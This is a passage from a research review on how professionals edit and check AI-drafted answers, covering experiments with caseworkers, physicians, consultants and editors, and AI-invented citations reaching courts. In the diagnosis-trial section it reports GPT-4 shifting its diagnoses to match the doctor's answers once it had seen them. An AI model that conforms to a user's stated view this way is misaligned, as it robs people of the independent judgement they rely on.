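| Quotation instead of paraphrase (Worledge and colleagues) | Not measured | Faster per sentence | Not measured |
| Claim-by-claim evidence (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) | Lower | No clear change in clicks | No clear change in editing; accuracy not measured |
| Coloured underlines on quotations (Xu and colleagues) | Higher | More hovers and brief looks at sources | Not measured |
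| Coloured numbers (Spatharioti and colleagues) | No clear change in perceived reliability | More follow-up questions | More accurate when the model erred |
| Highlighted errors and omissions (MIT Sloan Management Review) | No significant change | More errors and omissions detected | Better error correction |
| Reading or writing first, or similarity highlights (Ashktorab and colleagues) | Not compared | Not compared | No significant protection against hallucinated drafts |

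The designs that improved accuracy showed people where to look. The less successful ones gave people more evidence to examine or had them put extra effort into every draft, even those without errors. This probably explains some of the difference in results, but the studies also varied in size and in how easy the errors were to fix. Only the Accenture experiment showed a gain for professionals editing prose, and nobody has yet repeated it on source-grounded drafts with highlights from a fully automatic tool.

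### When the mark itself is wrong

A green underline in the storytelling assistant meant that the quoted words closely matched a document. It didn't mean that the document was right or up to date, or that the quotation supported the point. One participant called some of the assistant's answers about hydrogen misleading, and another noticed outdated sources. The assistant would also underline in green an accurate quotation from the old abortion case that Lexis+ AI cited, or the statement from the Indian exam exercise.

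The software may also have missed bad quotations. Xu and colleagues checked the 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the model had made up. But they didn't check the roughly 1,250 green ones, so the share of bad quotations that the software missed is unknown.

An omission that PaperTrail misses would be even harder to notice. In one test on biomedical abstracts, its method recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked. If it fails to extract a claim from a paper, that claim can't appear on a red card, and the reader may assume that the answer is complete.

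A simple calculation shows when such mistakes would matter. Suppose a tool flags a share *s* of the errors in a draft. Reviewers catch a share *a* of the flagged errors and a share *b* of the others. The overall catch rate is then:

*c* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

Suppose reviewers catch half of all errors in an unmarked draft. When a tool flags possible errors, they catch 90% of the flagged errors but only 20% of the others, because they relax when they see no warning. If the tool flags 60% of the errors, reviewers catch 62% overall. If it flags 30%, they catch 41% and would do better without the tool. With these invented figures, the tool must flag at least 43% of the errors to be worth using.

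None of these experiments reports *b*. The Accenture researchers planted some errors without highlighting them, but MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't give separate results for those errors.

Marks of approval seem to be the easiest to drop. In the SUV experiment, adding green highlights to red ones raised accuracy by only five percentage points, which could easily be chance. At Accenture, the group with purple highlights on probably correct text took much longer than the group without highlights, and found no more omissions than the group that saw only warnings. Showing only warnings would avoid approving a bad statement, although reviewers may still treat unmarked text as safe. An organisation can test this by planting a few errors that its tool doesn't flag and counting how many its reviewers find.

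## When does a person with an AI draft do better than either alone?

People who work with AI suggestions usually do better than people who work alone, but often worse than the AI alone. To do better than either, a person has to contribute something the AI lacks and recognise which of its suggestions to reject. In recent experiments, caseworkers and doctors often accepted bad suggestions and ignored good ones.

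These experiments test what people do with right and wrong AI output, which determines how much a better draft improves the final answer. None of them compares grounded with ungrounded drafts.

### Better than the person, or better than both

An organisation can compare a person who uses AI with the same person working alone, or with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. If the law requires a professional to sign every answer, the professional with AI only needs to do better than the professional without it. If the organisation is deciding whether to have a reviewer, the AI's score on its own matters too.

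*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but fell 0.23 short of the better of people alone and AI alone.

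When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from the same study show this contrast. In both, people saw the AI's prediction before making the final decision, and the AI was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right (calculated) |
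|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% | about 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | about 88% |

The last column assumes that people and the AI made their mistakes independently. If so, at least one of them was right on about 88% of the hotel reviews, which left plenty of room to improve on the AI. People made the results worse because they overrode the AI at the wrong times. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than guessing.

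These averages are a rough guide to editing drafts. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from fixed options, and only about 10% from tasks where they created open-ended work. On the creative tasks, a person and an AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between it and the loss of 0.27 on decision tasks was statistically significant. The experiments all appeared by June 2023, so few could have used a model as capable as GPT-4.

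### What right and wrong suggestions did to caseworkers

The Los Angeles experiment by Gosciak and colleagues shows how the same people respond to AI of different quality. Experts on errors in SNAP cases helped the researchers write 770 questions based on the kinds of mistakes that agencies make. Each of the 125 caseworkers answered 45 of them. A control group of 31 saw no suggestions, while the other 94 saw a suggestion for each question. Between 24 and all 45 of the suggestions each caseworker saw were right.

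The suggestions came without policy citations, so caseworkers had only their own knowledge to check them against.

| Suggestions | Average accuracy of the suggestions (calculated) | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.0% |
| Low accuracy (53% to 73%) | 63% | 57.1% |
| Medium accuracy (80% to 93%) | 87% | 73.2% |
| High accuracy (96% to 100%) | 98% | 76.3% |

Even the least accurate suggestions helped on average. But in all three groups, caseworkers would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion.

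The averages combine easy and hard questions, which had very different results. The next table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers had both right and wrong suggestions. Its last two columns are calculated from the other three, assuming that caseworkers respond to a right or wrong suggestion the same way regardless of the chatbot's overall accuracy.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Suggestions help caseworkers if chatbot accuracy is above | Caseworkers beat the chatbot if its accuracy is below |
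|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% | 67% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% | 52% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% | 29% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion from the chatbot cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75% to 29.7%. Many who would have answered correctly on their own must have followed the chatbot, which is overreliance. A right suggestion added only ten percentage points, so the chatbot has to be right more than 81% of the time on these questions to raise accuracy overall.

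On hard questions, caseworkers underrelied on correct suggestions. Unaided, they got 22.4% right, about what they would have scored by guessing among four or five options. With a correct suggestion, they got 67.7% right, so they still chose a wrong answer nearly a third of the time, even though their own knowledge was of little use on these questions.

A caseworker with a chatbot does better than either alone only if the chatbot is accurate enough to help the caseworker but not so accurate that it does better by itself. On easy questions, no chatbot can meet both conditions, because the calculated thresholds require it to be right more than 81% of the time and less than 67% of the time. No chatbot can meet both on medium questions either, but the gap between the thresholds is small enough that chance could explain it. On hard questions, the chatbot would have to be right between 17% and 29%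 of the time, which is too inaccurate to deploy.

The figures for easy questions need some caution because there were only four such questions. The researchers also sorted questions by how well the control group had done on them, so the "easy" ones may include some where that group was lucky. When the researchers had several wrong suggestions to choose from, they used the most plausible, so an ordinary chatbot's mistakes might be easier to spot.

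Overreliance and underreliance probably both happened because caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and they didn't agree with it significantly less often when it was less accurate. Those who had agreed with it more on earlier questions tended to keep agreeing, which suggests that habit mattered more than the quality of the answer.

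Caseworkers' years on the job were only weakly related to their scores. The best predictor was how accurate they believed the chatbot to be. Even the worst version of the chatbot was about as accurate as an unaided caseworker, so those who trusted it more tended to score higher, whether or not they had good reason to trust it.

### Why better suggestions helped less and less

Once the suggestions were about 80% accurate, caseworkers' accuracy began to level off. From the low to the medium group, the suggestions' average accuracy rose by about 24 points and the caseworkers' by 16. From medium to high, the suggestions' accuracy rose by another 11 points but the caseworkers' by only three. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

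Caseworkers' scores flatten once the chatbot is accurate enough, so the benefit of grounding depends on how good the chatbot was without it. Caseworkers' answers would improve a lot if retrieval turned a poor chatbot into a decent one, but much of the improvement from good to excellent might never reach the client. Nava's chatbot got 85% of the experiment's multiple-choice questions right, which is in the range where caseworkers' scores flatten. It got 76% on open-ended versions of the same questions, which are closer to what advisers ask.

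Despite the plateau, caseworkers may have been equally sceptical of chatbots at every accuracy level, ignoring about a quarter of right suggestions throughout. A more accurate chatbot gives them more right suggestions to ignore, so the gap between its score and theirs widens. If they had always responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did on the 35 questions, each extra point of chatbot accuracy would have added about half a point to their own, and the step from medium to high would have added six points instead of three. Only 17 caseworkers were in the medium group, so that difference could easily be chance.

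Gosciak and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of trust. They propose telling caseworkers how accurate the chatbot is, or adding word-for-word policy citations. They are now testing whether citations improve accuracy. The trivia experiment with Theta gives only modest reason to expect that they will, because sources had no clear effect on how often people accepted right answers.

### Doctors who left out good recommendations

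The caseworkers picked from a list, but the 101 physicians in Wu and colleagues' NOHARM experiment wrote plans in their own words, which is much closer to editing a draft. Their plans improved modestly when they could use GPT-5.4 or any tool they liked, but physicians with AI still scored below the leading models working alone.

One reason is that many doctors made little use of the AI. In the 222 cases where a doctor messaged the GPT-5.4 assistant, they sent an average of 1.8 messages, and doctors who sent more did not write better plans. Plans scored higher when doctors had used AI than when they hadn't, but this is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, because doctors who chose to use it may have differed in skill or had different cases.

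In these conversations, GPT-5.4 also often recommended an appropriate test, treatment or follow-up that the doctor then left out of the plan. Doctors, in turn, thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if each doctor had kept their own plan and added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice.

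That calculation is the best evidence here that a professional and a current model can make up for each other's omissions. Because the scoring also penalised harmful recommendations, the calculation suggests that these doctors lost more by leaving out the AI's good advice than they would have by adopting its bad advice.

However, the GPT-5.4 advice that the combined plans beat was written in response to whatever the doctors typed. A model may do better when it receives the full case and a careful request for a complete plan, so the result doesn't show that doctor and model together would beat the best the model can do alone.

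The scoring may also exaggerate how far doctors trailed the models, because the AI grader often marked implied actions as missing. A busy doctor may leave out routine counselling that any colleague would take for granted, while a model spells it out. Doctors and models received nearly identical instructions to be thorough, but they may have interpreted "thorough" differently.

### From a chatbot on the side to a structured comparison

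An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), made this problem widely known. In late 2023, 50 physicians each worked through up to six unpublished diagnostic cases based on real patients. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. For each case, all the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers blind.

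The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. All the surviving transcripts show that the physicians did use GPT-4 when they had it. But the researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the physicians wrote theirs as they worked. The 92% therefore partly reflects better prompting.

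The task mattered too. *Better Together* (2025), from the Boston hospital BIDMC, reports a trial in which physicians decided how to manage hypothetical patients. Those with a chatbot scored significantly higher than those without, and spent nearly two minutes longer on each case. About 3.7% of their answers could have caused mild to moderate harm, compared with 5.3% in the other group. The potential for severe harm was nearly the same in both.

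In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) then tried to make GPT-4 more useful on the same diagnostic cases. They instructed it to analyse each case, set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticise each diagnosis. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to see GPT-4's analysis either before or after giving their own.

Doctors using GPT-4 averaged 85% when it went first and 82% when they did, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the doctors who used it. The structured comparison seems to have closed most of the gap from the earlier trial, but the doctors still did not measurably improve on GPT-4 alone.

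Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the improvement over the earlier trial. It probably helped, but about 39% of the doctors in the new trial used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one, and more practice may have made them better at using it. The 75% baseline also came from the second group's answers before they saw GPT-4's analysis, so some of their later improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

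Among the doctors who answered before seeing GPT-4's view, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw it. GPT-4 was stronger than these doctors, so copying it without thinking would also have produced far more gains than losses. The result therefore doesn't show that they were good at choosing which advice to take.

### When AI help lowered accuracy and raised grades

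In the medical trials, the AI was at least as good as the doctors. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment that included a case where the AI was worse than the people. The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some working without AI and some with GPT-4. Half of those with GPT-4 also received training in writing prompts.

About half of the consultants worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. Those who used it finished more of the task than those who didn't, and graders rated the quality of their work about 30% higher. The consultants who had done worst on an earlier task without AI gained the most, as the weaker law students did in the first Minnesota trial.

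The other participants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in interviews with company insiders, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a good deal of human guidance.

| Consultants | Right recommendation | Coherence, out of 10 |
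|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompt training | 60.0% | 7.3 |

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that consultants who used GPT-4 to recommend a brand were less accurate but argued their recommendations better. GPT-4 raised coherence scores even among consultants who chose the wrong brand. The graders who scored coherence did not know which brand was right. Wrong answers written with GPT-4 scored roughly 6.8 to 7.1 after adjusting for other differences, while right answers written without AI averaged 6.0, so a client who judged the reports by how well they read would often have preferred the wrong one.

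Prompt training seems to have made results worse, although the gap between the two GPT-4 groups was only marginally significant. Consultants with the training also finished faster, so they may have spent less time on the interviews.

This result is an exception to the average pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, because people were better than the AI at this task but did worse with its help. It is only one task, chosen because GPT-4 would fail at it, so it shows that such harm can happen but not how often. Newer models might well get it right. The same danger exists wherever a professional can't tell in advance which tasks a model handles badly.

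### What a reviewer has to contribute

A reviewer can improve on a draft if she has a skill or information that the model lacks. The people who were better than the AI at identifying birds had such a skill. The information might be a fact about the case. For example, if the Georgia client mentions on the phone that her daughter has started paying for the petrol, the adviser should question the draft, even though it was correct for the question the adviser typed.

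The experiments hardly tested this advantage. Caseworkers answered from a short client profile that the chatbot's suggestions also reflected, and the doctors worked from written cases that the models could read too. The doctors couldn't examine the patient, phone a relative or remember last year's visit. The experiments therefore probably understate what professionals add at work.

Knowing more is not enough, though. Most consultants could find the right brand unaided, and most caseworkers could answer the easy questions, but many in both groups gave wrong answers with AI help. The caseworkers did worst when the answer depended on details such as the client's age or disability, as in the Georgia client's case. They got 33.1% of these questions right unaided, but only 6.9% with a wrong suggestion. An organisation most needs a reviewer in these cases to notice that the general rule doesn't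 apply.

The reviewer must also be able to tell good output from bad, and the evidence on this is the most discouraging. Caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot were almost unrelated to its accuracy. In the consulting experiment, the usual signs of careful work, such as a clear and well-supported argument, did not indicate whether the recommendation was right. Grounding could help most here, because the reviewer can check the answer against a source instead of relying on her memory or the quality of the prose. However, the experiments on visible sources found that few people open them.

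Finally, the reviewer and the model need to make different mistakes. In the NOHARM experiment they did, which is why combining their recommendations would have helped. An organisation can lose this advantage by showing the model the professional's answer first. When GPT-4 answered first in the diagnosis trial, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in only 3% of a sample of cases, compared with 48% when it had already seen the doctor's answers. The model seems to have adjusted its opinion to match the doctor's. A professional who wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep her own view out of the prompt until the model has answered.

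Seeing the AI's answer first can sway the person. In that trial, doctors who saw GPT-4's answer first scored slightly higher, probably because GPT-4 was usually right. With a less reliable model, the same influence could do harm.

### Does a better model leave less for the reviewer to do?

Better models make it harder for review to help, because they leave fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. By the error-rate formula, if 20% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who catches 20% of the wrong ones helps only if she spoils fewer than 5% of the right ones. That limit falls to about 1% if 5% of drafts are wrong, and to about 0.4% if 2% are wrong. The caseworkers spoiled 15% to 32% of right answers, depending on how hard the questions were. An editor would probably spoil fewer, since a draft stays as it is unless she changes it, but she could also catch fewer errors for the same reason.

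An article in Medical Economics argues that within a few years AI alone may deliver better care than physicians using AI, and that physician oversight could leave patients worse off. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that radiology is an exception for now, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. Both claims fit the meta-analysis, in which adding a person helped only when the person was better than the AI at the task.

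Yet these experiments can't fully support the argument for removing the reviewer, because they used written cases that supplied all the relevant facts. A model that reasons better still can't use facts the client never gave it, although access to case files and email would give it more of the adviser's information. Average scores can also miss the purpose of review. An organisation might accept reviewers making a few answers worse if they reliably caught the rare draft that would seriously harm someone. NOHARM partly accounts for this by giving severe errors 24 times the weight of mild ones, and AI alone still did better than doctors with AI.

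A second AI model may also do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues had models review one another's plans, and the results improved when a strong model did the final review. Teams of models from different companies outperformed a model checking its own work by an average of 2.6 percentage points, probably because their mistakes overlapped less. Such a reviewer costs little to run and doesn't get tired, so it could check every plan for missing tests or treatments. The doctor could then spend more time on what only she can find out from the patient.

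## How much do people change a draft, and which errors do they leave in?

Some professionals send most drafts unchanged, while others discard most of them or rewrite them almost completely. The amount of editing doesn't show whether the final answer is right. The errors they miss seem to be mainly plausible but wrong details and missing information, because neither is obvious when reading the draft.

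Editing prose differs from choosing an answer because any text the editor leaves unchanged goes to the client. The studies below help explain catch rates and spoil rates, but none compares how people edit grounded and ungrounded drafts.

### Measuring an edit

The most familiar measure is edit distance. The standard version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. If a draft gives the Georgia client's deduction as $12.13, correcting it to $161 takes three changes: replacing the 2 with a 6, and deleting the decimal point and the final 3. Swapping two paragraphs can take hundreds of changes, though it may not change the meaning.

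In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) tested how well edit-distance measures track editing effort. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 200 accounting questions from memory, and four experts each corrected all 200 answers, with reference answers to consult. Across the 800 edits, Levenshtein distance correlated with editing time at 0.68.

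Their own measure gives less weight to text that an editor moves or copies. A compression algorithm reads a text from left to right and cuts it into the longest pieces that have already appeared. If LZ(*X*) is the number of pieces in a text *X*, the distance from a draft *S* to an edited text *T* is:

*d* = LZ(*S* followed by *T*) − LZ(*S*)

A paragraph that the editor has only moved adds very few pieces, because it already appears whole in *S*. When the researchers added the reference answer to *S*, so that text pasted from it also added few pieces, the compression measure's correlation with editing time rose from 0.71 to 0.81, while the correlation for Levenshtein distance fell to 0.59. People who edit with a source open may well paste from it, so the compression measure probably suits them better. Neither measure includes time spent reading a source without changing the draft.

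Another approach compares content. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, start with a clinician's own reply to a patient and have a model look for each of its sentences in the AI draft. Let *M* be the content that matches, *A* the content that the clinician would have to add, and *D* the content that she would have to delete. The score is:

edit-F1 = 2*M* / (2*M* + *A* + *D*)

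The score measures how closely a draft's content matches the clinician's reply, and 1 is an exact match. Three small open models averaged 0.10 on real patient messages. Their drafts covered 26% of the content in the clinicians' replies, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched those replies. Adding five retrieved examples to the prompt raised the score to 0.13, so retrieval improved the match slightly at best.

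No clinician edited these drafts, though, and a clinician might be willing to send a reply that differs from the one she would have written. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) says that editing may take physicians longer than writing. Edit-F1 doesn't measure that time. It estimates how much people would change, and it counts additions and deletions equally, although deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one.

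### Fluent drafts get fewer edits

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each. Some were the published abstracts of 45 recent papers. GPT-4o had written the others from excerpts of the same papers, which the editors could read beside the draft. The researchers told some editors whether a person or an AI had written the abstract. Editors earned a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, picked at random.

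| Draft written by | Editor knew the source | Average edit distance, in characters | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Person | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors who didn't know who had written each abstract changed GPT-4o's abstracts less than human-written ones. They rated the AI abstracts more readable, at 73 out of 100 compared with 68, and made fewer changes to abstracts they found readable. However, editors with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more. Perhaps their experience with academic writing made them less influenced by fluent prose.

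Telling people whether a person or an AI had written the abstract narrowed the gap between how much they changed human and AI drafts, mainly because they made fewer changes when they knew a person had written it. The remaining difference could be due to chance.

The lighter editing had no clear effect on acceptance. However, reviewers judged whether each abstract represented the research adequately compared with the published version, not how many factual errors it contained. The experiment therefore shows that people edit fluent drafts less, but it doesn't show whether they leave more mistakes in them.

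### What eye surgeons changed and what they let stand

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told the model what to change. Other doctors in the group then rated the answers blind.

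| | Wrote from scratch | Edited the draft | Instructed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 (24%) | 51 of 144 (35%) |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Answers that began as AI drafts scored higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than answers that doctors wrote themselves. Most of that advantage must have come from the drafts, since the doctors usually didn't change them. Length may also have helped, as the doctors' own answers were often only about a sentence long. The raters didn't compare the edited answers with the original drafts, so the study can't show whether editing improved the drafts.

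When the doctors made changes, they mostly cut or added material. Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 rewordings. Many of the changes shortened an answer or adapted it to local practice.

An edit can remove an error without supplying the right answer. For example, GPT-4o wrote that surgeons don't put a needle into the eye during cataract surgery. One doctor changed this to say that some steps do use needles. Another told the model to remove the sentence, which got rid of the false statement but left an error of omission unless the rest of the answer mentioned needles.

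The doctors also let through advice they wouldn't have given themselves. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. A surgeon who would have said two weeks left it in because it was "not completely wrong". He said he edited only where he strongly disagreed. The draft's advice may not have been an error, since surgeons' advice varies, but a reviewer with that standard would also pass many slightly wrong answers.

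### Which drafts clinicians use in patient messages

Clinicians who answer real patients use drafts much less readily. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. They started from the AI draft in 58% of cases, and only 43% of those replies kept more than a tenth of its text, so about three-quarters of all the replies contained little or nothing from the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts.

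*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in live trials seldom used drafts and nearly always had to edit them. The cataract questions were general ones that many patients ask, but the answer to a real message often depends on the patient's history. At the Dutch hospital, for example, a draft advised a patient to send in a stool sample once norovirus had cleared, after about three weeks. The clinician saw that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation, and recommended waiting four weeks after the virus.

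Clinicians also review drafts by choosing which ones to use. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran an AI error checker on 1,570 drafts at Stanford. It found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among the 1,438 that they discarded. The types of error that fell most from discarded to used drafts included incomplete replies, a lack of empathy, another patient's data and the wrong name in the greeting, all of which a clinician can spot quickly.

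Some subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. Failures to recommend more urgent care were more common by 1.1 percentage points, incorrect clinical guidance by 0.9, missing advice about when to seek help by 0.4, and missing alternative diagnoses by 0.3. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that clinicians tend not to use drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtle ones.

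That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The checker found only 36 errors in all the used drafts, so each of these increases could come from one or two errors. The checker was also unreliable. In 100 of the drafts that a physician reviewed, the checker found 58% of the errors the physician labelled, and fewer than half of the checker's labels matched the physician's. The counts also describe the drafts before editing, so clinicians may have fixed some of these errors before replying.

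A better test is to plant errors in drafts, as Biro and colleagues did in a 2025 simulation with primary care doctors. Chen and colleagues cite that study to argue that clinicians' oversight can't prevent harm to patients in real time.

### Why citations help less with what is missing

Imagine that a lawyer in Rochester, New York, is reviewing a memo on whether her client can sue. The memo cites four cases. She looks up each one and confirms that it exists, that the quotations are exact and that the memo describes the ruling correctly. The memo's advice is still wrong, because it leaves out a recent decision that bars the client's claim. That decision came from the regional division of the state's appeals court, so the trial judge must follow it.

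Checking the four cited cases is a limited task, and links make it quicker, but the lawyer has to redo the research to find the missing one. Williams gives a missed controlling authority as an example of an omission, and reports that a New York judge called this a major problem with AI-generated filings.

How much a citation helps with an omission depends on where the missing information is. The Georgia adviser may come across the $161 deduction on the page the draft cites, but the lawyer could read all four cases in full without learning of the later decision. She might find it with a citator, a tool that lists later decisions citing a given case, but only if the missing decision cites one of the four.

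If citations help reviewers catch only errors of commission, they help less when more of the errors are omissions. As a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors of commission and 10% of omissions, and citations raise the first figure to 80%. If the two kinds of error are equally common, the overall catch rate rises from 25% to 45%. If omissions make up 80% of errors, roughly their share of severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark, it rises only from 16% to 24%.

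Evidence on clinical notes is similar. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from what doctors and patients say, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review can therefore work very well, at least when the text should match what someone said. But omissions may be especially hard to find, according to the same article.

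### How a draft's wording steers its editor

Starting from a draft can also lead people to leave out things they would have included on their own. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) studied 30 people who were new to audio description, the spoken narration that makes videos accessible to blind and low-vision viewers. Each person described one short video from scratch and edited AI drafts for four others. Two drafts came from only an instruction to describe the scene. The other two came from a system that was also given professional guidelines, the video's transcript and its earlier scenes.

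One cooking video displayed the instruction "1/2 tsp baking powder", which both kinds of draft omitted. Of the 16 people who described that video from scratch, 14 included it. Of those who edited a draft, 5 of the 8 with the better draft added it, but only 1 of the 6 with the worse one did. The worse draft needed so many other repairs that its editors may have had little attention left for omissions.

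Editors also left false statements in the drafts, even the better ones. In a draft about an origami video, editors corrected a statement that the paper was folded diagonally, but only 1 of 13 corrected an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed 90. The correction changes only two characters, but a viewer who followed the draft would fold the paper wrongly.

Do and colleagues suggest that some of these problems come from anchoring, in which initial information pulls later judgements towards it. For example, one person editing a clip from the film *Tangled* added an action that the draft had missed but still called Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did. The missed angle is weaker evidence of anchoring, because nobody described the origami video from scratch, so people might have misjudged the angle even without a draft. The baking powder comparison includes people without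 a draft, but it covers only one instruction and few editors.

Editors kept 93% of the better drafts and 67% of the worse ones, according to a score that combines wording and timing. The higher rate for better drafts probably reflects both better quality and less scrutiny. If grounding improves drafts in a similar way, editors may have more time to look for omissions but still miss the small errors that remain.

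Hiding a draft's source can also lead an editor to replace a correct detail with a wrong one. One of the better drafts described fritters served with chili sauce, which came from the text that accompanied the video on YouTube. The editing screen didn't show that text, and the video showed only a red sauce. One participant changed the chili sauce to ketchup.

### Can an AI second reader find what people miss?

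The available tests suggest that AI checkers have trouble with omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

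In one case, Litvak deleted a paper's statements about registering the study in advance and reporting every measure. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them. No system flagged the omission. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have, but the benchmark didn't test people. It also doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so it gives no catch rate for omissions alone.

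The jump from 71 to 93 suggests that different systems make different mistakes, much as Wu and colleagues found when models reviewed one another's treatment plans. But combining systems produces more comments to read. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. Some of those that didn't match a planted error may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but others may have been false alarms that could lead an editor to spoil correct passages. Litvak did not measure how many were false. The tests ran in March and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

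Giving the checker examples to compare the draft with seems to help. Chen and colleagues ran their error checker with and without similar past messages and the replies clinicians had sent. With these examples, the checker found 58% of the physician's error labels, up from 29%, and 44% of its own labels matched the physician's, up from 23%. This is a fairly clean test of grounding because the model and the task stayed the same, but it applies to the checker rather than the writer. Even with the examples, the checker often missed violations of clinic procedures, some of them unwritten.

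To find omissions, it may work better to have a second model answer the question independently and then compare the two answers. Redoing the research takes a lawyer much longer than it takes a model. The second model should probably use a different search, since the same search of the same collection could easily miss the same case.

### Invented cases that reached the courts

Courts keep finding invented cases, even though these should be among the easiest errors to catch, because a reviewer can look up the name. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions in which generative AI produced hallucinated content, usually fake citations. The list had 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,184 by October 10, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Williams gives a count of more than 2,293.

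Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by late October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The Bureau searched only published judgments from that year and also counted other problems, such as undisclosed AI use.

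Many of these filings probably had no professional review. The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), reports that most of the dozens of AI-related errors in court this year came from people without legal training who were representing themselves. But the same report describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited a case that didn't exist, apparently after reading an AI response during an internet search. An AI answer that appears among search results can easily look as if it came from a source.

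Even a lawyer who knows about the problem may fix only its most visible part. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which defendants told the court that the opposing side's brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer who filed it admitted using AI to revise it without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so the invented quotations became misgrounded claims, which are harder to spot.

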